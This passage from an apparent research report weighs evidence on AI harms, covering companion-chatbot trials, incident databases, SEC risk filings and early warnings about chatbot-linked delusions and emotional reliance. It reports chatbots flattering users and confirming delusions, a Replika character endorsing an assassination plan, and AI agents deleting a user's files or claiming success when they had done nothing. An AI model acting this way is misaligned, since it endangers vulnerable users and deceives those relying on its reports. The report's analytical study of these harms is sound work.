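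In the randomised comparisons, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, at equal amounts of use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. Even these comparisons are shaky, because the voices led people to chat longer, and adjusting for time spent removes part of any effect the voices had.

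In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a trait. They altered a language model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included expressing emotions, claiming life experience and showing interest in the user as a friend would. They could set the strength of the trait, and they assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

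The relationship-seeking versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They still made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want the model more while liking it less. The effect on attachment peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, so an operator that made its characters as warm as possible might leave users less attached than one that made them moderately warm.

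The trait had no discernible effect on emotional health after four weeks (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). A prediction that emotional health would fall by an average of at least 0.1 SD in a month would have been wrong, at least for this dose and these adults. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the estimate was 0.04 SD and the interval again included zero. The trial supports the link from warmth to attachment and weakens the idea that attachment soon makes the average adult unhappy. It provides little evidence about people who chat for hours every night, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people.

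A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), also found little. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the groups did not differ overall in loneliness or human relationships. The word games were more habit-forming. But comparing only the final scores of two groups this small will usually miss differences below about 0.4 SD, so the trial can rule out only large effects.

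Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 SD more. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

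This is the strongest evidence so far that chatbot use can reduce contact with people, but the chatbot was used differently from a companion app. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A few said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. A chatbot may therefore displace human contact even if it never presents itself as a friend, whereas the companion graph places the cause in traits of companionship.

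The results also don't support a simple link between heavier use and greater harm. Giving up AI helped heavy and light daily users about equally, though it helped people with older accounts more. Another reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to become more sociable. Those in the 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others, and 14% of them dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the others. Zhao and colleagues found similar effects after adjusting for the dropouts, but such adjustments can't account for every difference between people who leave and people who stay.

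The longest study of an actual companion app is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. This result is consistent with the graph, but both findings come from the same survey, so users could have lost touch with people first and turned to the app afterwards.

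### Losing a companion

Researchers could not ethically take AI companions away from thousands of attached users to test whether those users grieve, but companies do it for other reasons. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play worldwide, then restored it in March for users who had signed up before February.

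In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the update as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might. The regulator's order set the timing, so a decline in users' mental health can't have caused the update. They compared Reddit posts from before and after it and concluded that the change had led to mourning and worse mental health. They also surveyed 101 active users and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, but the sample came from Replika forums, where the most devoted users gather.

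Posts are an awkward outcome measure because people choose when to write them. Suppose 100 users each write one post a month, 13 of them negative. If the 13 unhappy users start writing four posts each, the forum will have 52 negative posts out of 139, or 37%, although nobody has become unhappier. A change in posting frequency alone could therefore produce almost all of the rise from 13% to 38% that De Freitas's team later reported for Replika. Given what users wrote, it is very likely that some were more upset, but the percentages can't show how many.

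A single event could also coincide with some other bad news. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reduces this problem by analysing 19 changes or closures with clear starting dates, which are unlikely to all coincide with other bad news. It tracks expressions of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal feelings, loneliness and grief in each app's forums. According to a summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), anxiety, stress, suicide-related expression and grief intensity rose immediately. The effects tended to be worse when the change broke the continuity of the relationship or the company gave users little help with the transition. Studying many events doesn't solve the problem that the data only cover users who post.

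The evidence on GPT-4o is similar. After OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users wrote as though someone had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who was "in full grief mode" and regretted not getting to say goodbye. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 6,262 posts about collective action to keep the model, 11% of those it could classify. These posts fit the graph's link from a product's withdrawal to time spent campaigning. But people who used GPT-4o for spreadsheets and accepted its successor had no reason to join the campaign. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), apparently no published study had tested the claims behind the backlash as of March 2026.

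In the randomised trial of relationship-seeking models, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how sad they felt when conversations ended. They found that the relationship-seeking versions raised these ratings by 6 points out of 100. Sadness rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access.

Together, the studies support the prediction that losing a companion distresses some users. They don't show what share of users it affects, how long the distress lasts or whether it ever contributes to a death, as Knox and colleagues fear. A study could answer the first two questions by surveying a random sample of users, including those who never post, before a closure and at intervals afterwards.

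### Selection, rare harms, ethics and access

Three kinds of study can overcome some of the obstacles to testing. In a staged release, an operator gives a new version to a random group of users first. In a withdrawal experiment, volunteers stop using the product for a while. A natural experiment uses a change someone else made.

| Obstacle | Staged release | Withdrawal experiment | Natural experiment |
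|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people choose companions | Chance decides who gets the new version | Chance decides which volunteers stop | The change affects users regardless of their mood |
| The harm is rare | Feasible with hundreds of thousands of users | Rarely feasible | Feasible if health records identify users |
| The harm is slow | Feasible if some users keep the old version for a year or more | Detects only effects that fade quickly | Feasible if someone surveyed users beforehand |
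| Researchers may not cause the harm | Acceptable if they expect the new version to be safer | Acceptable with consent and monitoring | The researchers do not cause it |
| The operator holds the data | The operator must cooperate | Researchers can recruit users themselves | Public posts are available, but not from typical users |

Rarity is the hardest obstacle for independent researchers. Suppose one in 10,000 users of the safest possible app would seriously injure themselves in a year, and a flaw doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about this many users in each group:

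7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

That is 470,000 people in all, about 750 times as many as in the withdrawal trial. The companion app has five million users, so its operator could run such a comparison, but almost nobody else could. Researchers need fewer people if they measure a more common hazard, such as users in danger confiding in a character while nobody who could help knows. They would still need separate evidence of how often that hazard leads to injury.

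The operator could easily test the notifications that a character misses the user by switching them off for a random half of its adult users for six months, then asking both groups how many hours they spend with friends. If switching them off added less than half an hour a week with friends, the prediction that they damage friendships would have failed. The test is ethical because it only removes something that might be harmful. It would reduce use by some minutes per day, which may be why an operator would hesitate to run it or publish the result.

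Randomly assigning individuals can't detect every social harm. If half the teenagers in a town got a safer version of a chatbot, their friends in the other half might benefit too, and the difference between the groups would shrink. An operator could randomly assign whole towns instead and survey all their teenagers, including those without the app. The operator would need many towns, because two towns may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots.

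Natural experiments also need a comparison group. Replika's update would have been more informative if the company had removed erotic role-play only in Italy, since researchers could then have compared Italian users with others over the same weeks. A company that has to withdraw a companion could help researchers by withdrawing it at different times in different countries, and by letting independent researchers survey users before the first withdrawal.

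Harm to minors remains the least tested. The relationship-seeking trial and the goodbye experiments included only adults, for good ethical reasons, but a 15-year-old may respond differently. Staged releases of safer features could provide some evidence about teenagers without exposing them to a new danger. For the rarest harms, such as one death per million users, even the operator's five million users would be too few for a test. Evidence of those harms will come mostly from individual cases, in which nobody can observe what would have happened without the app.

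## Comparing predicted risks with recorded incidents

Public databases now hold thousands of cases in which an AI system contributed to harm, and anyone can compare a list of predicted risks with these records. In one such database, the AI Incident Database, contributors submit press reports and volunteer editors review them.

Comparing predictions with incidents requires one set of categories for both, usually a harm taxonomy. Coders assign every prediction and every incident to a category, and can then compare each category's share of the predictions with its share of the incidents. If 5% of the predictions and 20% of the incidents concern fraud, the people making predictions may have paid fraud too little attention. Alternatively, coders can check for each incident whether the responsible organisation had predicted that category of harm beforehand. This takes more work, because they must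 find out who was responsible and when the harm began, but they need it to calculate the hit rate, which is the share of incidents whose category had been predicted.

### Model cards, research and the news

Developers who share AI models on the website Hugging Face can attach a *model card*, which describes what the model does and where it may fail. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times. The researchers compared these mentions with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

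| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%). Both also occur in practice, making up 27% and 24% of the recorded incidents.

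Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, which are more common among the incidents than in either list. Socioeconomic harm is much more common in the researchers' list than among the incidents, but here they call the researchers forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. Both conclusions may be right, but if researchers are credited with foresight whenever they predict a harm more often than it is recorded, no result could show that they had raised a false alarm.

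### Why a difference in shares is no proof of a miss

Four per cent of 37,401 mentions is about 1,500, so developers predicted malicious use many times, though often in text copied from another card. Suppose the companion app's analysts list 25 harms, one of which is that blackmailers will write characters to coax secrets out of users. That harm is only 4% of the list, but if 22 of the next 100 incidents are blackmail of exactly this kind, the analysts foresaw all 22. Equal shares can be just as misleading. If 22% of the predictions concerned hacking and 22% of the incidents were deepfake scams, both would count as malicious use, and the shares would match even though nobody had predicted the scams.

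Shares also have to add up to 100%, so if thousands of developers paste the same warning about bias into their cards, the share for fraud falls even though nobody is less worried about fraud.

The lists also describe different systems. Most models on Hugging Face are language models, whereas the incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray. The comparison did not test whether the warnings came before the incidents. Many of the incidents happened years before July 2024, so a developer could have read about one and then added a warning about it.

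The choice of taxonomy also affects the results. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks with an older taxonomy that has no category for technical failures. The share of risks classed as discrimination and toxic content rose from 44% to over 62%, because the language model doing the sorting had to put technical failures in other categories.

### Matching incidents to company filings

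Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must describe their important risks in public filings. These filings provide dated predictions from named companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18,229 filings by 328 companies and 9,001 AI incidents from three databases. Language models sorted both into the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. Their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from the filings (kappa 0.92 and 0.89).

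For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed before and after the event. The table shows whether the company had disclosed that type of risk by the time of the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

| Disclosure of the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

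The hit rate, counting only warnings that came before the incident, is (845 + 7) ÷ 1,901 = 45%. The table covers only incidents, so it leaves out false alarms.

Coverage varied greatly with the kind of harm. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and security flaws, but only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power. These figures fall to 62% and 1% if types of harm that companies disclosed only after the incident are excluded. Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use were in between, with 55–64% of incidents never disclosed.

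The share of incidents whose type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because the number of incidents that the filings covered grew, from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. The number they did not cover barely changed, at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, so the falling share does not show that companies learned to anticipate harm.

Companies had also lengthened their lists of AI risks. The share disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions when a company began disclosing a type of risk. Only 6% of these followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Most companies were probably responding to the general alarm about AI, since 94% of the new disclosures came in 2023 or later, after the release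 of ChatGPT. Longer lists alone would have raised the companies' hit rate.

### What the shuffling test shows

The gap between system failures and social system harms may exist only because the companies that had many system failures also happened to write long lists of risks. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within each year.

Suppose a company has two malfunctions and two cases of disinformation in a year, and its filing warned only of malfunctions. The filing therefore covered 100% of the malfunctions and 0% of the disinformation. Randomly reassigning the four risk labels among the incidents gives each incident a 50% chance of receiving the type in the filing, so both figures average 50%. Any gap that remains after this reassignment must come from differences between companies or years.

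After 1,000 such shuffles, the average was 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Differences between companies and years can therefore account for about 25 points of the 61-point gap. The other 36 points reflect which harms companies include in their filings. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned of 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

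The test cannot show whether an overall hit rate of 45% is good. Shuffling leaves each company with the same set of risk types and almost the same filings, so the total stays near 45% regardless of what the company foresaw. Judging the total would require comparing each filing with random lists of the same length.

### Wider categories, fewer misses

Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the match with broader categories. In one version, a filing counted if it disclosed any risk in the same domain, out of seven. In another, it counted if it disclosed any harm from AI.

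| What counts as a match | Disclosed before the incident | Never disclosed | System failures never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 45% | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7) | 53% | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 71% | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Every row uses the same filings and incidents, so the companies' apparent success rises only because the test gets easier. With seven domains, a warning that a chatbot may give inaccurate answers counts as a prediction of damage to the news media, since both belong under misinformation. That alone means many social system harms are no longer counted as missed.

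Even with 24 types, the hit rate may be too high. Two language models read a sample of 94 incidents whose type the company had disclosed both before and after the incident, and each judged that the matching passage described the harm in 89 of them. But one model judged that only 46 of the passages concerned the same kind of system or use. Many of the others were as general as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as a match when its Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. If only the specific passages counted, and the sample is typical, the hit rate would be about (46 ÷ 94) × 845 ÷ 1,901 = 22%.

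The same companies foresaw 22%, 45%, 53% or 71% of the incidents, depending on how broad a category counted as a match. A hit rate means little unless the person reporting it says how close a match had to be. The narrowest match is the most relevant for an operator deciding what to fix.

### Warnings written for investors

Filings are a poor proxy for hazard analysis. A company has to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so it has to disclose harm to other people only if that harm may cost the company money. A filing may omit a danger that engineers have studied for months, or include a warning that a lawyer copied from a competitor and nobody in the company has looked into.

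The text of the filings fits this purpose. For 383 of the incidents that involved AI safety, failures and limitations, the company had disclosed the risk type at some point. For 245 of these, the relevant passages described harm only to the company, such as fines or lost revenue. After an incident involving a type of risk they had already disclosed, companies in 88% of cases left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

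Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents (5%), but its engineers had surely foreseen more than that. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to the investors of such a large company. The 2% for social system harms has a similar explanation, since people who suffer from a weaker press or a more powerful monopoly seldom have anyone to sue. The figure is good evidence that investors don't hear about these harms, though people in the companies may still have thought of them.

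The study also leaves out 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company registered with the SEC. This excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and would exclude the companion app's start-up. Misuse by malicious actors makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the records often include no company name. In the category closest to the companion app, overreliance and unsafe use, Tesla discloses the dangers of its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely do not disclose those of their chatbots.

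### How the recorded harms arose

Incident records can also show whether analysts look for causes in the right places. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, distinguishes six ways AI systems cause harm. The right-hand column applies them to the companion app.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example in the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Someone builds a system to do harm. | The operator trains characters to frighten lonely users into paying. |
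| Misuse | A user turns the system to a harmful purpose against its developer's intentions. | A blackmailer writes a character that coaxes out secrets. |
| Attack | Someone exploits a security flaw. | A hacker tricks a character into revealing another user's notes. |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased. | The filter misses a hint of suicide. |
| Failure of human oversight | The person who should catch an error lets it pass. | A contractor dismisses a report because the filter raised no alarm. |
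| Integration harm | A system that works as intended does damage in its setting. | A character is such good company that a boy stops seeing his friends. |

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann found 89 AI failures, far more than any other mechanism. This supports testing models for errors, but such tests can't detect a failure of oversight. In one British case, software flagged 97% of the recordings of an English test as suspected cheating, and human reviewers still confirmed more than half of the accusations. Integration harm is even harder to find by testing. Chicago's gunshot detectors sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help. STPA and impact assessments at least direct the analyst's attention to the staff and the setting, although nobody has shown that they would have identified these harms.

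For another 48 incidents in the sample, Hoffmann couldn't determine whether a user had misused an ordinary system or someone had built one to do harm. Outsiders usually can't tell which model produced a fake picture, and even the victim may never learn. When the model is unknown, the incident can't be used to score a developer's prediction that people will misuse its model.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) hand-coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound or video. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, often with deepfakes, and 56 involved false statements by a model. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as a woman whose face appears in fake pornography, so an analyst who considers only users would miss these victims.

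Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was unintended and fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since deepfakes usually target someone other than the user, but the studies also used different methods. The earlier study used a language model to classify incidents. Li and colleagues recorded at most two harms per incident and chose the most severe, judging severity partly by how many people a harm could affect, which favours harm to third parties and society. When a report was unclear about whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst case. They caution that the reports can't establish what caused a harm.

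### What reaches an incident database

All these comparisons treat incident records as a sample of real harm, but journalists and editors choose which harms get recorded. Suppose deepfake scams cost a hundred people their savings, and another hundred people slowly lose their friends because of a chatbot. If journalists report 20 of the scams and one of the lost friendships, about 95% of the recorded incidents will be scams. An evaluator would then think an analyst who predicted scams had shown foresight, and suspect that one who predicted loneliness had raised a false alarm.

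Hoffmann expects integration harm to be underrepresented because the press prefers events that are striking or already part of a public debate. Li and colleagues add that students and employees hide their unauthorised use of AI, and that companies have little reason to publish problems they find in their own tests. In the study of filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Coverage also favours large firms in English-speaking countries. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. These companies have so many users that they would have many incidents in any case. But the databases would be less likely to record similar harm from a small companion app in Vietnam or Peru.

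Incidents also vary in scale. Hoffmann points out that one entry can cover a single event or a series of events. The British test led to thousands of cancelled visas, yet it can count as one incident, the same as a chatbot's insult to one student. A category's share of incidents therefore doesn't measure its share of the people harmed.

Incident dates cause a subtler error. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was later by a median of 117 days. Using the later date throughout would have wrongly counted 106 incidents as predicted, because the company had added the warning to its filings after the harm began but before the later date.

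Slow and diffuse harms are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. The databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires it to be sudden. Hoffmann gives the effect of AI companions on human relationships as an example of a harm that rarely appears as an incident. The coders recorded overreliance, addiction and self-harm once each among the 499 generative AI incidents.

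Compulsory reporting would correct some of this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Hoffmann recommends a mandatory system that also collects details of the AI involved, which could establish whether the harm came from misuse or from the system's design. But operators can only report what they notice. They might learn that a user had injured himself, but nothing alerts them when a boy stops calling his friends.

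### Complaints that never become news

People describe some of these harms themselves. Rowe and colleagues collected Reddit posts between January 2025 and June 2026, and about 8,500 of them expressed grief over a changed or withdrawn AI companion. These posts surged within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o, and again when it permanently retired the model in February 2026.

Rowe and colleagues also found harms too ordinary for newspapers to report. Employees complained that managers had ordered them to use AI without understanding its limits, so they had to correct its output on top of their usual work. Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, described losing control. One found that an agent had deleted all the files in a home directory. Others said that an agent had reported success when it had done nothing, so they didn't notice the problem until later.

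An evaluator could use such posts to check predictions that would look like false alarms if compared only with an incident database. But two researchers agreed with the language model on only 70% of a sample of posts it had selected as describing harm from AI. User frustration is the largest category, with 45% of the posts, and many of those are routine complaints about a product. Nobody verified that the events took place, whereas an editor has at least reviewed the entries in the AI Incident Database.

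Posts also underreport harm to society, which people can rarely trace to a particular product. More than 70% of posts describe harm to the person writing. A teenager who had never installed a companion app would have no reason to mention AI in a post about feeling lonely, even if the app had drawn his friends away.

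## Harms that were predicted before they were observed

Incident counts can show that someone expected a kind of harm, but learning why they expected it and what happened to the warning requires tracing individual warnings from publication to the later evidence. This section includes a warning if it appeared in a dated text before the first documented case and stated who would be harmed and how. "Chatbots may damage mental health" is too vague to include because it fits almost any person and any illness.

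It is hard to establish that a warning came before the harm, because it is hard to decide what counts as the first case. Of the four warnings below, only the one about wrongful arrests clearly came first. The later evidence also varies in strength, from allegations in lawsuits to harms that a system demonstrably helped to cause.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that AI chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to report, but Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as saying that he had tried ChatGPT himself and had a "gut feeling" about the risk. He reasoned that a chatbot seems alive although its user knows it is a machine, and that this conflict could unsettle a vulnerable person. Dolan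 (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis*, describes his hypothetical examples, including a person who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot and another who believed they had devised a climate plan with the chatbot to save the planet.

The editorial specified a group, an effect and a mechanism, but not how many cases there would be or when. Whether it came before the first case depends on whether Jaswant Singh Chail counts as one. Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika character called Sarai, and the court heard that he thought she was an angel. When he described himself as an assassin and asked if she still loved him, the chatbot replied, "Absolutely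 I do." Gizmodo reports that the judge said he had become psychotic. Prosecutors claimed that he had not decided to act until he told Sarai what he was thinking, but nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot.

OECD's *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) dates the public reports to 5 July 2023, the month before Østergaard's editorial. The editorial therefore came too late to count as a prediction about chatbots in general, but Østergaard deserves credit for predicting the harm for ChatGPT and similar general-purpose assistants, for which Dolan says there were no verified cases.

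The editorial had about 100 views a month until May 2025. That month, 21 months after its warning, the press began to describe people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with ChatGPT. In June, the editorial had more than 1,300 views. The best-known case was that of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with the chatbot. It allegedly told him that he was one of a few souls sent to wake others from a false world, and encouraged him to give up his medication.

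Evidence from clinical records followed in 2026. Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) describes how Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a larger study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which classified 28 of 215,712 mental health patients as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. That is about one patient in 7,700, compared with one in 4,900 with chatbot-related delusions in Denmark. The Danish rate is probably too low, because doctors there were unlikely to ask patients routinely about chatbots. The Tennessee rate is probably too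 low as well if doctors there were equally unlikely to ask.

The Vanderbilt researchers also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but had apparently never used it. This fits the scepticism of *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary noting that earlier patients believed they received secret messages from radio and television. Without chatbots, some of the patients who used them might have built their delusions around something else. In 64% of the chatbot cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones. Judging by these patients, "amplify" would have been a better word than "generate" for what Østergaard feared.

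The timing of the cases is weaker evidence of a link to GPT-4o than it seems. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released the model in May 2024, which the researchers connect with its tendency to flatter. But 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so about 16 cases would have fallen in that period if they had been spread evenly. Far more people were also using chatbots by then.

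Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues' *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026) found a similar cluster in 185 reports from users and their relatives to a support group. Most of the harms with a reported date began between April and September 2025. The researchers note that in April OpenAI admitted making GPT-4o too flattering and let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but they add that growing use could explain the cluster. The survey's timing could also explain it, since it opened in August 2025, just after the first wave of press coverage, when people would have remembered recent trouble best.

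Clinicians found clear signs of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the false belief. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52). The reports come from people who wanted to report harm, so they can't show how common such harm is.

The reports raise a problem with Østergaard's prediction about people prone to psychosis, because anyone who becomes psychotic can be called prone to it afterwards. Only 11 of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but people can be prone to psychosis without a diagnosis, so this doesn't show that the danger extends beyond the group he named. A fair test would measure proneness first. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux measured it among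 young adults and found that those at higher risk reported more delusion-like experiences with chatbots. But they asked about both in the same survey, and people at risk of psychosis have more such experiences with or without a chatbot.

The proposed mechanism has changed too. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that chatbots mirror a user's language, produce highly personal content and agree without checking beliefs against reality. Their three features do not include the conflict between "alive" and "machine". In Dolan's account, the 2023 editorial already mentioned that a chatbot may confirm far-fetched ideas. But Dolan was writing in August 2025, when agreement had become the leading explanation, and a summary written then could easily overstate how much the editorial emphasized that point.

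None of this shows that chatbots cause delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, but it excludes logs without signs of delusion, so it can show how such conversations develop but not how often they occur. Drugs are an obvious rival explanation in the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Østergaard told his university that he was quite certain of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it. He has proposed experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with its users.

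At first he had asked only that clinicians get to know the technology so that they could recognise the symptoms. Two years later, doctors in his own region still weren't routinely asking patients about it. Psychiatric Times (2025) accused the companies of excluding mental health professionals from chatbot training and of failing to monitor the harm. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. It also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, though most of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

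### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

In August 2024, OpenAI warned in the *system card* for GPT-4o, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it ran, that users might come to need less human contact. This could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. During testing, some people had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, and one told it that this was their last day together. OpenAI said it intended to study the question.

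Weidinger and colleagues had already included harms from treating chatbots as human in their 2022 taxonomy. OpenAI added an observation of its own product. Its warning meets the inclusion rule only if one excludes companion apps, because Replika users had mourned their altered companions in February 2023 and Megan Garcia's son had died in February 2024. Garcia did not sue Character.AI until that October.

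On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it praised absurd plans and endorsed users' anger. The company withdrew it within days. In May, it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. It launched the update because the small group of users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

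This is an unusually clear record of a company overriding a warning. The testers objected based on a vague impression, while the case for launching was supported by numbers. Nobody had measured "emotional reliance" in a way that could delay a release, although the system card had identified the problem eight months earlier.

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

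Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update was released, so the update can't have contributed to his death, though people often mention the two together. An earlier version of GPT-4o may have contributed, and the family's lawyers have the chat logs, which are much better evidence than most incident reports contain. The logs can't show whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had written something else, so the causal claim remains an allegation. Researchers' trials of chatbot use have been far too small to detect an effect on suicide.

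If the allegations are true, the system card correctly predicted the first half of the pathway, in which people would become attached to a general-purpose assistant and might withdraw from others. Its passage on reliance did not mention that a chatbot might discourage a teenager in danger from seeking help. The paper by Knox and colleagues cites suicides that had already led to lawsuits, so it did not predict such deaths either.

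OpenAI acted on part of its warning by working with MIT on studies of emotional use, which it published in March 2025. But research is a slow response when the product changes every few weeks, and OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT only in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued.

### Sexual images made without consent

Most of the well-known warnings about deepfakes came after people had already been harmed. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of well-known actresses. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron published their influential paper on the dangers in 2018. In 2019, the company Deeptrace, which tracked deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent.

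One could still predict what would happen if a large social network offered such a tool to everyone. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a "spicy" mode for sexual content to its image and video generator. A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked American authorities to investigate. The mode did not yet work on photographs that users uploaded, but the coalition warned that xAI was one small step from releasing a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes.

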